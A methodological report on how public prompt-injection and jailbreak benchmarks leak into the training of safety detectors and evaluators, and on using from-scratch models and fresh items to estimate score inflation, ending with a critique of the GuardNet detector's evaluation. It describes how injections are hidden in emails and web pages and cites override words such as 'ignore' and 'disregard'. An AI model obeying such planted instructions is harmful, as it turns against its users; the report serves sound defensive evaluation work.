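# Using models trained from scratch as contamination controls for safety benchmarks

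## How a safety benchmark becomes contaminated, and what counts as a clean model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare models. Contamination means that a model's training data included those items. A contaminated model may score well by recalling them, and researchers can't tell recall from ability by the score alone. Most research on contamination concerns tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, but the problem also affects two kinds of system that developers use alongside a language model for safety. A detector, also called a guard or guardrail model, labels an input as an attack or as benign. An evaluator, or judge, grades another model's answers in a safety test.

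The systems that safety benchmarks test usually start from a general model trained on a large amount of web text, which may include the public attack collections on which developers then report accuracy. One proposed check is to score these systems alongside a model trained from random weights on only a fully listed corpus. In this report, exposure means that a model's training data includes any benchmark text, at any stage of training and with or without labels. Contamination is exposure to the test items themselves. Inflation is the part of a score due to contamination, and it can be zero.

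### How developers build detectors and evaluators

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the model treats as new instructions from its developer or user. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets the model to ignore its safety training and produce output it never should. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, makes roughly this distinction and criticizes public datasets for often mixing the two.

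Training a detector takes two stages. During pretraining, a network becomes a pretrained backbone by learning to predict missing or following words across a huge corpus, with no labels about attacks. During fine-tuning, the developer trains the backbone further on texts labelled as attack or benign, so that it outputs a score for each new input. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) documents one case in unusual detail. Li and Liu fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-base, a Microsoft model from 2021, in three passes over about 61,000 benign and 15,700 injection samples, most of them from 20 public datasets.

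Evaluators vary more. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six. Some were fine-tuned classifiers, such as Llama Guard, which Meta built on Llama-2-7B. Others were general models given only a grading prompt. Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt agreed with the majority vote of three experts on 90.7% of 300 prompt-response pairs, Llama Guard on 72.0% and a string-matching rule on 56.0%. A hundred of the pairs came from XSTest, a test suite that was already public, so even the choice of an evaluator can rest on examples that a recent underlying model may have seen in training.

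### The public datasets

Six collections come up repeatedly, and one of them is deepset/prompt-injections. According to *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, by the software company deepset, it was one of the first public injection datasets, and the company built it from attacks and ordinary questions, with translations of both. HiddenLayer found that the dataset's attacks mainly try to provoke politically biased speech, so a high score is weak evidence of performance on other injections.

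AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), contains harmful requests that a language model wrote from examples the researchers supplied. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) tests its own detector on 16 public benchmarks and uses 520 of these requests. JBB-Behaviors, the dataset in JailbreakBench, contains plain harmful requests and matched benign ones, with no injections or jailbreak wording, though it is easy to mistake for a set of attacks. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its benign match asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used donations. An injection detector that labels all 200 requests "not an injection" is therefore correct.

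BIPIA covers indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material the model processes for its user. To build it, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, wrote 250 malicious instructions and inserted them at three positions in documents from five kinds of task. The combinations produce over 700,000 prompts, but someone needs to see only the 250 instructions to have seen every attack in the set.

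XSTest and NotInject test for false alarms. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, along with unsafe contrasts. For NotInject, Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences around words typical of injections, such as "ignore". Meta's PromptGuard judged only 0.88% of these sentences correctly. LlamaGuard3 judged 99.71% correctly but caught only 28.28% of the attacks in the same study. A detector that never raises an alarm would get a perfect score on NotInject. The same caution applies to newer results, such as the finding in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) that Llama Guard 4 flagged only 3 of NotInject's 339 prompts.

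| Dataset | Public since | Attacks or harmful items | Benign items | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset/prompt-injections | 2023 | 263 injections | 399 | deepset |
| AdvBench | July 2023 | 520 harmful requests | none | Zou and colleagues; size from Goehausen and Sousa |
| XSTest | August 2023 | 200 unsafe prompts | 250 | Röttger and colleagues |
| BIPIA | December 2023 | 626,250 training and 86,250 test prompts | none listed | Yi and colleagues |
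| JBB-Behaviors | April 2024 | 100 harmful requests | 100 | Chao and colleagues |
| NotInject | October 2024 | none | 339 | Li and Liu |

### Reading a detector's score

The comparisons mostly use two measures, and both need attacks and benign inputs in the same test. One is AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign input, which is 0.5 for a detector that scores at random. Suppose a detector gives four attacks the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four benign inputs the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

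F1 depends on the threshold the operator sets. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four attacks and one benign input. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, and recall, the share of attacks that are flagged, are therefore both 3/4. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four attacks but adds a second false alarm. This raises F1 to 0.80 and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

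F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the test. A detector that flags everything gets 67% on this example, but it would get 84.44% on Goehausen and Sousa's data, where about 73% of the items are attacks. An F1 of 85%, which can be respectable on another benchmark, would therefore be barely better than flagging everything on theirs.

### Routes into the training data

The simplest way for a safety benchmark to become contaminated is for a model to be pretrained on web data that contains it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found 1,803 jailbreak responses in JailbreakBench's companion repository, 940 marked as successful, all in plain-text files with no content filter or access control. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that new benchmarks soon turn up in other repositories, forums and derivative datasets, so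 a developer who excludes the original file may still train on its contents. Benchmark authors also reuse older data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier ones. For example, 18% of the harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors come from AdvBench and had been public for nine months when JBB-Behaviors was released.

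A training corpus can contain a benchmark's labels as well as its texts. A dataset file often lists the label in the column next to the text, and in a collection made up entirely of attacks, such as AdvBench, the file's title is enough to reveal the label. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) compares contamination with and without answers by pretraining GPT-2-small, a small model, from random weights on three corpora: an ordinary corpus, the same corpus with the test texts added, and the same corpus with the test texts followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer.

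A third route is reuse in fine-tuning, where the model is deliberately trained on each text together with its label. The training list of InjecGuard includes 546 of the 662 deepset prompts, 1,116 items from the training part of BIPIA and all 450 XSTest prompts. The XSTest prompts are all labelled "benign", including the 200 unsafe ones, because none of them is an injection. Li and Liu did not test on XSTest, but anyone who now tests their detector on it is testing the detector on its training data. This overlap is known only because they published the list. They report that the other dedicated detectors they compared rely on closed data or undisclosed training details. When the training data are available, leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) offers a partial check, in which the researcher trains on every source but one and tests on the one left out.

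Contamination is hardest to trace when it comes through synthetic data. A developer may ask a large model to write training examples, and if that model has seen the benchmark, its output can reproduce or paraphrase test items that appear nowhere on the developer's list of training data. InjecGuard shows a milder version of this problem. To reduce false alarms, Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign training sentences around words that their detector wrongly flagged, using the same prompt that had generated the NotInject test set. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.31% to 87.32%. No test item was in the training set, and the improvement may well be real, but the same model and prompt produced both the training and test sentences, so only a test set from another source could show how far the gain generalizes.

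Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, have a name for that situation. Earlier taxonomies, they write, sorted contamination by severity, by the assumptions of detection methods or by the form of the overlap. They sort it by the remedy that each type survives:

- Direct contamination is the item itself in the training data, in any wording.
- Derivative contamination is the source material from which the item was written.
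- Temporal contamination is later knowledge that gives the answer away.
- Distributional contamination is a familiar pattern in an otherwise new item.
- Acquired contamination happens during the test, when a model with tools looks the answer up.

Keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination. Direct and distributional contamination matter most for detectors, because new injections often repeat old formulas. The scheme works better as a checklist than as a measurement tool, because when two outside coders applied it to 29 documents, their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

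### From availability to inflation

Goehausen and Sousa give one of the strongest warnings about contamination. They write that public injection datasets, such as deepset's collection and BIPIA, "almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of any modern foundation-model-derived detector". They say this applies to their own system too, and describe the problem as one the whole field shares.

Angulo and colleagues infer contamination from the datasets' availability. They did not search a pretraining corpus or probe a model for memorised items, and they leave it to later work to compare scores with how often each source appears in indexed corpora. The inference is good for backbones pretrained well after a dataset's release. It cannot hold for DeBERTaV3, which is older than all six datasets and is the backbone of both deepset's own detector and InjecGuard. These detectors could have been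 exposed to the test items only in fine-tuning or some other later training. Researchers can use such dates and training lists to sort systems into contamination tiers, which are groups with the same documented likelihood of exposure to the items. For many closed systems the correct entry is "unknown", which Angulo and colleagues accept as a valid answer on their reporting form.

Proof that a model saw a benchmark's test texts in pretraining would not establish that its score is inflated. Pretraining on an attack's text without its label teaches a network to predict the words, but the network has to learn the boundary between attack and benign from labelled examples. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, tested this on 25 text-classification tasks. He pretrained BERT and GPT-2 a little further on either the unlabelled test texts or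 an equal number of independent texts from the same task, then fine-tuned both versions on the same labelled examples. Compared with no extra pretraining, the independent texts raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points on average, depending on the set-up. Using the test texts instead changed the result by between −0.39 and +0.48 points. That gap was no different when he deliberately overtrained GPT-2 on the test texts, or when he repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B classifying by prompt alone.

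The GPT-2-small experiments seem to contradict Dubey's result. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in these experiments contaminated pretraining raised performance on all the tasks tested, with a U-shaped relation to the number of repetitions. Much of the conflict may come from the studies' different baselines. The GPT-2-small study compared contaminated models with one trained without the added texts, while Dubey compared them with models trained on equally relevant text, which his figures show helps by several points. A backbone pretrained on thousands of injections from the web could therefore be a better detector even if the particular test items contributed nothing. However, Dubey's experiments cover at most 500 texts per task and no attack datasets, and a web corpus may contain many copies of the same item.

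When leaked test examples include their labels, inflated scores are more likely but not certain. *Data Contamination* (2022) pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test examples, fine-tuned it, and compared its accuracy on seen and unseen items. The model sometimes memorised the labels without becoming more accurate on the seen items, depending on the learning rate and where the examples appeared in the corpus.

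When a detector's benchmark score is inflated, the system looks safer than it is, and an operator may then connect an assistant to an inbox and trust the detector to stop whatever arrives. This is a different kind of harm from that of an inflated score on a capability test such as mathematics, which makes a model look more capable than it is. HiddenLayer warns that detection rates on old datasets climb as defenders train on known attacks. Detectors are therefore best prepared for published attacks, but attackers can write new ones. On XSTest or NotInject, inflation hides false alarms instead. If an evaluator's score is inflated, its mistakes affect the results of every model it grades.

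### Cleaning the model or cleaning the test

A clean-by-construction baseline is a comparison model that cannot have seen the test items, because everything in its training is known and checked. In practice, this means a model trained from scratch, either a small network that starts from random weights or a logistic regression fitted directly to a listed training set. A model does not qualify just because it is old or small. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from GPT-2 Large and acknowledges that its weights might already be contaminated, because its training corpus is not public. The paper therefore treats its measured effects as a lower bound.

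Pretrained components and synthetic data can also contaminate a baseline. Word vectors pretrained on an undocumented corpus carry information from that corpus into the model, and synthetic examples from a large language model may do the same with its training data. A contamination check has to look for paraphrases and translations of the test items, which a search for exact matches will miss.

The alternative is to keep the model and replace the test with fresh items, which were either written after the model's training ended or never published. Fresh items rule out direct contamination even in a closed system, though the model may still be familiar with an old template. Al-Lawati and colleagues list two drawbacks. Private tests are harder to verify independently, and constantly renewed tests make it difficult to follow progress over time. A clean baseline avoids both problems because it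 uses the existing public benchmark. However, it is always a different model from the detector whose score is in doubt, so the gap between their scores reflects whatever else pretraining supplied as well as any contamination. Fresh items avoid this problem by testing the detector itself.

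## What the comparison can show, with numbers

A clean baseline and a set of fresh items make up for each other's weaknesses, so a researcher can learn most by using both. In the invented example below, a pretrained detector and a from-scratch one have learned from the same labelled examples. Each classifies a public benchmark and a set of fresh items, which gives four accuracy scores.

| | Public set | Fresh items | Drop |
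|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained detector | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| From-scratch detector | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Lead of the pretrained detector | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points |

### The public scores alone

The pretrained detector leads by 10 points on the public set. Some of that lead may come from exposure to the test items, but pretraining also teaches a network other useful things, such as that "disregard" and "ignore" mean nearly the same thing, or what an instruction looks like in German. The from-scratch detector has to learn all of this from the labelled examples. Dubey's experiments showed that extra pretraining can raise scores by several points even when it excludes the test items. The 10-point lead could therefore include a good deal of inflation or none.

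If the from-scratch detector had also scored 95%, the listed training data would be enough to reach that score, and exposure would not be needed to explain the pretrained detector's result. But the from-scratch detector scored lower, and we can't conclude from this that exposure helped the pretrained detector without more evidence, because weaker language ability would produce the same shortfall. The same applies to real comparisons between small from-scratch networks and pretrained detectors, such as GuardNet's.

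A pretrained detector's score may be inflated even when a from-scratch detector matches it, because a mediocre detector that has memorised part of the benchmark can tie with one that has learned the task well. If both scored 95% on the public set, but the pretrained detector scored 80% on fresh items and the from-scratch one 93%, the drops of 15 and 2 points would be hard to explain without inflation. A match is therefore better evidence that the benchmark can be solved without exposure than that the pretrained detector has learned the task. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, similarly warn that a null result from a control comparison in medicine can't prove there is no bias, and that biases in opposite directions may cancel.

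What counts as a match also matters. With 200 public items and both detectors at 95%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 4 points, so a real lead of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) recommends specifying in advance what will count as a null result. Here that would mean choosing a margin within which the two scores are treated as equal. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points would take about 900 items.

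### Adding the fresh items

The pretrained detector loses 15 points on the fresh items. Not all of this is inflation, because the fresh items may simply be harder. The from-scratch detector has seen neither set and still loses 10 points. Subtracting one drop from the other gives the estimate, where P is the pretrained detector and S the from-scratch one:

estimated inflation = (P on public − P on fresh) − (S on public − S on fresh) = (95 − 80) − (85 − 75) = 5 points

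Economists call this a difference-in-differences and use it to estimate the effects of policies, for example by comparing wage changes in states that raised their minimum wage with those in states that did not. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy, the average in both groups would have changed by the same amount. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) states this assumption formally. For the two detectors, it means that the pretrained one would also have dropped by 10 points if it had never seen the public items. Nobody can observe that directly, because the detector exists only with the training it had.

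Epidemiologists reach the same formula using negative control outcomes, which a treatment can't affect but which share the biases of the outcome under study. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of older people in which flu vaccination appeared to reduce hospitalization both for influenza (risk ratio 0.82) and for injuries (risk ratio 0.83). A flu vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, so the likely explanation was that people who get vaccinated also look after their health in other ways. In the detector example, the public score corresponds to influenza and the fresh score to injuries. The pretrained detector's 5-point lead on fresh items estimates what it gains from language ability, and subtracting this from its 10-point lead on the public set again leaves 5 points. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that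 this subtraction is correct if the bias is equally large for both outcomes.

The fresh items are a valid control only if exposure to the public items doesn't also improve scores on the fresh ones. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning four small language models on data that included 100 leaked mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases, relative to problems that were not leaked. Comparing the original problems with their paraphrases would therefore have revealed only about 6 of the 25 points. Fresh items that reword public ones will likewise tend to understate inflation. Newly written attacks should be less affected, though a detector that learned a common template from a leaked benchmark will still recognise it in a new attack.

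There is good evidence that the subtraction can work when the two models are closely matched. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) applied the formula to Llama-2-7B models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They used paraphrased items instead of fresh ones and the clean base model as the baseline. The estimate averaged 18.7 points when the test set had been leaked. For two models trained only on the legitimate training data, it was −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The baseline was essential on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Paraphrasing had made the items harder, so even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals, a gap that would have looked like contamination without the subtraction.

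However, their baseline was the same model before contamination. A small from-scratch network differs from a pretrained detector in size, design and what it has learned about language, so there is much less reason to expect equal drops. A similar pretrained model with a known training history would be a closer match.

A researcher who doubts that the drops would have been equal can state how much they might differ. Opoku and Banahene treat the gap between public and fresh scores as the sum of an exposure part and an ordinary part, and assume that the ordinary part differs from the one in their control by no more than a stated amount. If the two detectors' ordinary drops could differ by up to 3 points, the estimate of 5 becomes a range from 2 to 8, before accounting for sampling error. If they could differ by 5 points or more, the range includes zero. In Opoku and Banahene's simulations with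 a true mismatch of 5 points, intervals that allowed for no mismatch contained the correct value only 44.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

### Why the scale matters

The drops so far have been measured in percentage points, and this choice can change the sign of the answer. Suppose the pretrained detector falls from 95% to 85% and the from-scratch one from 80% to 60%. The difference of the drops is 10 − 20 = −10 points, which would suggest that exposure had hurt the pretrained detector.

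Log-odds give a different result. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On this scale, the pretrained detector falls from 2.94 to 1.73, a drop of 1.21, and the from-scratch one falls from 1.39 to 0.41, a drop of 0.98. The pretrained detector's drop is larger by about 0.23, which suggests a little inflation. On the probit scale, which converts each accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, the difference is close to zero.

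| Scale | 95→80 against 85→75: difference of drops | Public score expected without exposure | 95→85 against 80→60: difference of drops | Public score expected without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +5 | 90% | −10 | 105% |
| Log-odds | +0.92 | 88.3% | +0.23 | 93.8% |
| Probit | +0.44 | 88.6% | +0.02 | 94.8% |

The columns of expected scores show what each assumption implies. In the first example, the three scales agree fairly well, giving an inflation of 5 to 7 points. In the second, equal drops in percentage points would mean that the pretrained detector would have scored 85 + 20 = 105% without exposure. That is impossible, so the figure of −10 points is evidence against the assumption and can't be used to estimate inflation.

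Real models show the same pattern. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the original test set to 95.5% on the new one, and a much weaker classifier's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Neither had trained on the test images, so a sound comparison should find about zero inflation. Subtracting the weaker classifier's drop from the best one's gives −9.6 percentage points in accuracy, about +0.28 in log-odds, and almost exactly zero in probits.

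Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that could explain this. Each test item has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a classifier with skill s gets an item of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Its accuracy on the whole set is then Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)). If the new items are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. In percentage points, the same shift lowers a strong classifier's accuracy much less than a weak one's. A from-scratch detector is usually weaker than a pretrained one, so comparing their drops in percentage points will tend to hide inflation in the pretrained detector's score.

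Probits or log-odds are therefore a better default than percentage points, at least for scores near the ceiling. On two new image test sets, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that a straight line explained 98% of the variation between models in raw accuracy and practically all of it in probits or log-odds. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation stayed curved in probits when a dataset contained spurious correlations, which are features that occur with the label in that dataset but have no real connection to it. Attack datasets are likely to have this problem, since the false alarms on NotInject suggest that many detectors have learned to treat words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack.

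No choice of scale is safe in general. Roth and Sant'Anna prove that parallel trends holds on every scale only under restrictive conditions. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, names random assignment as the most prominent case in which it does, but nobody assigns exposure to detectors at random. For two detectors, the choice of scale doesn't matter if they would have scored the same without exposure, or if the fresh items are no harder than the public ones for either detector. Researchers can try to approximate both conditions by building the strongest from-scratch detector they can and matching the difficulty of the fresh items to that of the public ones. They can also report the result on more than one scale, and not count it as a finding if its sign changes between scales.

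With enough baselines, a researcher could estimate the relation between public and fresh scores instead of assuming it. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) fits a curve to the scores of 20 reference language models and a random guesser. The curve predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on a similar reference benchmark, and inflation is the amount by which the actual score exceeds that prediction. In the paper's illustration, a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark is predicted to score 37% on the original, so an actual score of 72% is inflated by 35 points. For detectors, a researcher could fit the curve to many from-scratch models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of labelled data.

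The comparison is likely to be weakest at the top of the curve. If the pretrained detector outscores every from-scratch one on fresh items, its expected public score has to be extrapolated. Xiao and Cheng had a related problem when they grouped 69 language models by whether each model predated each benchmark. The clean models were few, old and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was +1.724 or −0.777 depending on how they weighted the items.

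### How many items it takes

Suppose each of the four scores in the first example comes from 200 items, and treat all the results as independent. An accuracy p measured on n items has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four scores add up:

(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.5225 / 200 = 0.0026

The standard error is the square root of this, or 5.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 10 points, so the estimate of 5 points of inflation has an interval from −5 to 15. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2.5 points requires 0.5225 × (1.96 / 0.025)², or about 3,200 items per cell.

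Detecting an effect reliably also takes many items. Xiao and Cheng use 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level. With 200 items per cell, that is 14 points, nearly three times the inflation in the example. Detecting 5 points would take about 1,600 items per cell. JBB-Behaviors has 200 prompts and NotInject has 339, so under these assumptions neither could detect a 5-point effect on its own, however many fresh items the researcher wrote. The deepset collection, with 662 prompts, could detect it only with about 6,400 fresh items.

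BIPIA's many prompts repeat a small number of malicious instructions, so the benchmark may be too small despite its prompt count. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for related items by treating each group as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was nearly twice the uncorrected one. The same correction should apply to BIPIA's repeated instructions and to the translations in the deepset collection.

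Pairing by item can recover some of the lost precision. Both detectors classify the same public and fresh items, and they will often fail on the same difficult ones. Subtracting their results item by item cancels out this shared difficulty. Miller gives the variance of such a difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If the two detectors' results have a correlation of 0.5 on each set, the interval in the example narrows from 10 points to about 7, and the number of items needed for plus or minus 2.5 points falls from 3,200 to about 1,700. A correlation of 0.5 is optimistic, since the maximum for right-or-wrong results with averages of 95% and 85% is about 0.55.

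*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) works through a similar case for two language models on 164 programming problems. The smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers to each problem. Averaging can help an evaluator whose verdicts vary between runs, but it won't help a detector that always gives the same input the same score.

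When each fresh item is a rewrite of a public one, the researcher can also calculate the four-score formula separately for each item. This removes more noise, but it brings back the problem that Opoku and Banahene found with paraphrases, since even a precise estimate of the 6 visible points would miss the other 19.

None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. Opoku and Banahene trained each of their four models four times, changing only the random seed, and the effect of a leak on the leaked wording varied by 8 to 9 points between runs of the same model. A from-scratch detector's results also vary with its random starting weights, and testing it on more items doesn't reduce that variation. The researcher should train it several times and include the spread in the interval.

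The calculation also applies only to accuracy. AUROC and F1 are not averages of item scores, so the researcher has to estimate their uncertainty by bootstrapping (recalculating the measure on many random resamples of the items). For F1, the public and fresh sets also need the same share of attacks.

### Keeping the baseline clean

All of this assumes that the from-scratch detector really is unexposed. A leak into the baseline is particularly misleading because it hides inflation in the pretrained detector. Suppose that 5 of the baseline's 85 points on the public set came from leaked items. Its true drop would then be 5 points instead of 10, and the estimate of inflation should have been 10 points instead of 5. A leak also makes it easier for the baseline to match the pretrained detector, which is the one result that seemed informative without fresh items. Four conditions have to hold:

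- The embeddings must start from random values along with the other weights. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment inside a network. With a vocabulary of 30,000 fragments and 128 numbers for each, they make up 3.84 million parameters, which can be most of a small network. A detector with downloaded embeddings may therefore be largely pretrained.
- The labelled training set must not overlap with the test. The effect of an overlap can be large even in a model that is already pretrained. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, against 42.47% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. It is safer to leave out the whole source dataset than only the exact test items. When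 Opoku and Banahene leaked half of a set of 120 problems to two small models, the advantage was not concentrated in the leaked half.
- No exposed model may have written any of the training text. Text from people or from fixed templates avoids this risk if the writers did not work from the benchmark. So does text from a model whose training ended before the test items were published.
- The developer must not use the test to choose between checkpoints (saved versions of the network) or to set the decision threshold. Dekoninck and colleagues count this kind of selection as a source of contamination even when no test item enters the training data. A validation set taken from the listed training data can serve the same purpose.

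Selection does more harm when the test is small. Recht and colleagues found no sign that years of tuning on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had given later classifiers an unfair advantage, but those test sets contain many thousands of images. On 200 items, the score of a detector with a true accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points. If a developer tests 20 equally good detectors with independent errors and reports the best score, its expected value is nearly 90%. Checkpoints from a single training run make similar errors, so choosing among them would raise the score less.

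A borrowed tokenizer is a smaller worry. A tokenizer splits text into the fragments a network reads, and developers usually build one by finding the most common character sequences in a large corpus. If that corpus contained a benchmark, the benchmark would only slightly change the tokenizer's list of fragments. The list has no room for whole test prompts and doesn't record which texts were attacks. It could still help the detector a little, for instance if "jailbreak" is a single fragment because the corpus discussed jailbreaks often. A developer can check this with little compute by building a new tokenizer from the listed training data, training the detector again and comparing the scores.

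## GuardNet: small networks trained from scratch against pretrained detectors

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with real detectors. The team, at the Brazilian company Quickium Technology, trained three small networks on public attack data and tested them alongside fine-tuned detectors and general language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. One of the detectors, ProtectAI v2, got an F1 of 1.000 on one test and 0.000 on another. A change of task explains this drop better than memorisation, the team's explanation, because the second test contains no prompt injections and ProtectAI v2 is designed to detect only those.

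### The three networks and their training data

GuardNet averages the outputs of three BiLSTM networks, which have about 47 million parameters in total. An LSTM processes a text one fragment at a time and stores its memory as a list of numbers. At each fragment, it multiplies the old memory by a "forget" factor between 0 and 1, then adds new information scaled by an "input" factor. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from the start of the text and another from the end, so it can use the context on both sides of a phrase. A final layer turns the result into a probability.

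GuardNet averages the scores of three networks and flags a prompt when the average exceeds 0.65. The first network raises few false alarms. The second was trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts and catches more jailbreaks. The third sorts prompts into 15 classes, and its score is the probability that a prompt is not benign.

A clean baseline needs embeddings that start from random values, but the paper doesn't make clear whether GuardNet's do. It describes the "models and tokenizers" as based on multilingual BERT, a pretrained model from Google. The sizes make it unlikely that GuardNet reused BERT's embeddings. Multilingual BERT has 768 numbers for each of its 119,547 text fragments, or about 92 million parameters, which is six times the size of one GuardNet network. With 128 numbers per fragment, the same vocabulary would take 15.3 million parameters, close to the 15 million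 that Neves and colleagues report for each network. They probably took only the tokenizer and trained new embeddings, though a compressed copy of the old ones would also fit the reported size.

The labelled training data are a bigger problem. The paper names some sources for each version of the system, including BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers labelled for harm, but gives no full list for the three final networks. It gives the limit on samples per source as 8,000 in one place and 50,000 in another. It also calls JBB-Behaviors "completely unseen" but reports no search for overlaps. Chao and colleagues took 45 of the benchmark's 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and two related collections, so GuardNet could have learned from some of them through another dataset.

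Overlap might also account for part of GuardNet's early progress. The first version scored an F1 of 0.46 on held-out prompts from the deepset collection. After the team added more public datasets, the next version reached 0.87 with the same architecture. They credit the diversity of the new data, but public injection datasets often copy from each other, and copies of the deepset prompts would also have raised the score. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) built a different detector from public data and found, by comparing content hashes (short codes that match when two texts are identical), that 18.6% of an early baseline's test set was also in its training data.

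### The scores on the two tests

The first test is a private set of 50 prompts, written by a language model, that covers injections, jailbreaks and benign requests. ProtectAI v2 scored an F1 of 1.000 and GuardNet 0.92. GuardNet's score depends on a threshold chosen on the same 50 prompts, and at a threshold of 0.5 it scored 0.77. Neves and colleagues warn against tuning a threshold on the final test. They treat the set as a feasibility check that is too small for claims of statistical significance. An F1 of 0.92 means about three to five mistakes, and even if GuardNet made five and ProtectAI v2 none, two equally good detectors would show a split that uneven about 6% of the time by chance.

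The second test is JBB-Behaviors, with 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. The table recalculates each F1 from the numbers of requests flagged.

| System | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Reported F1 | Recalculated F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87 | 19 | 0.828 | 0.845 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 8 | 0.807 | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| GuardNet | 85 | 53 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.747 |
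| deepset's DeBERTa detector | 81 | 50 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.650 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 100 | 87 | 0.692 | 0.697 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.802 |
| jackhhao's jailbreak detector | 8 | 9 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.574 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 100 | | 0.667 | 0.500 |

The last row is the baseline for the others. Half of the 200 requests are harmful, so flagging every request gives an F1 of 0.667. Neves and colleagues describe the F1 column as the maximum over all thresholds, but that maximum could not be below 0.667, because a detector at the lowest threshold flags everything. The 0.000 for ProtectAI v2 and the other scores below 0.667 must therefore come from a fixed threshold.

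GuardNet's 0.714, by contrast, comes from a threshold of 0.80 that the team chose by searching on JBB-Behaviors itself. If they had done the same for ProtectAI v2, the gap would have been at most 0.047 instead of 0.714. One of GuardNet's three networks scores exactly 0.667 on its own. The full system flags 53 of the 100 benign requests and classifies 66% of all requests correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

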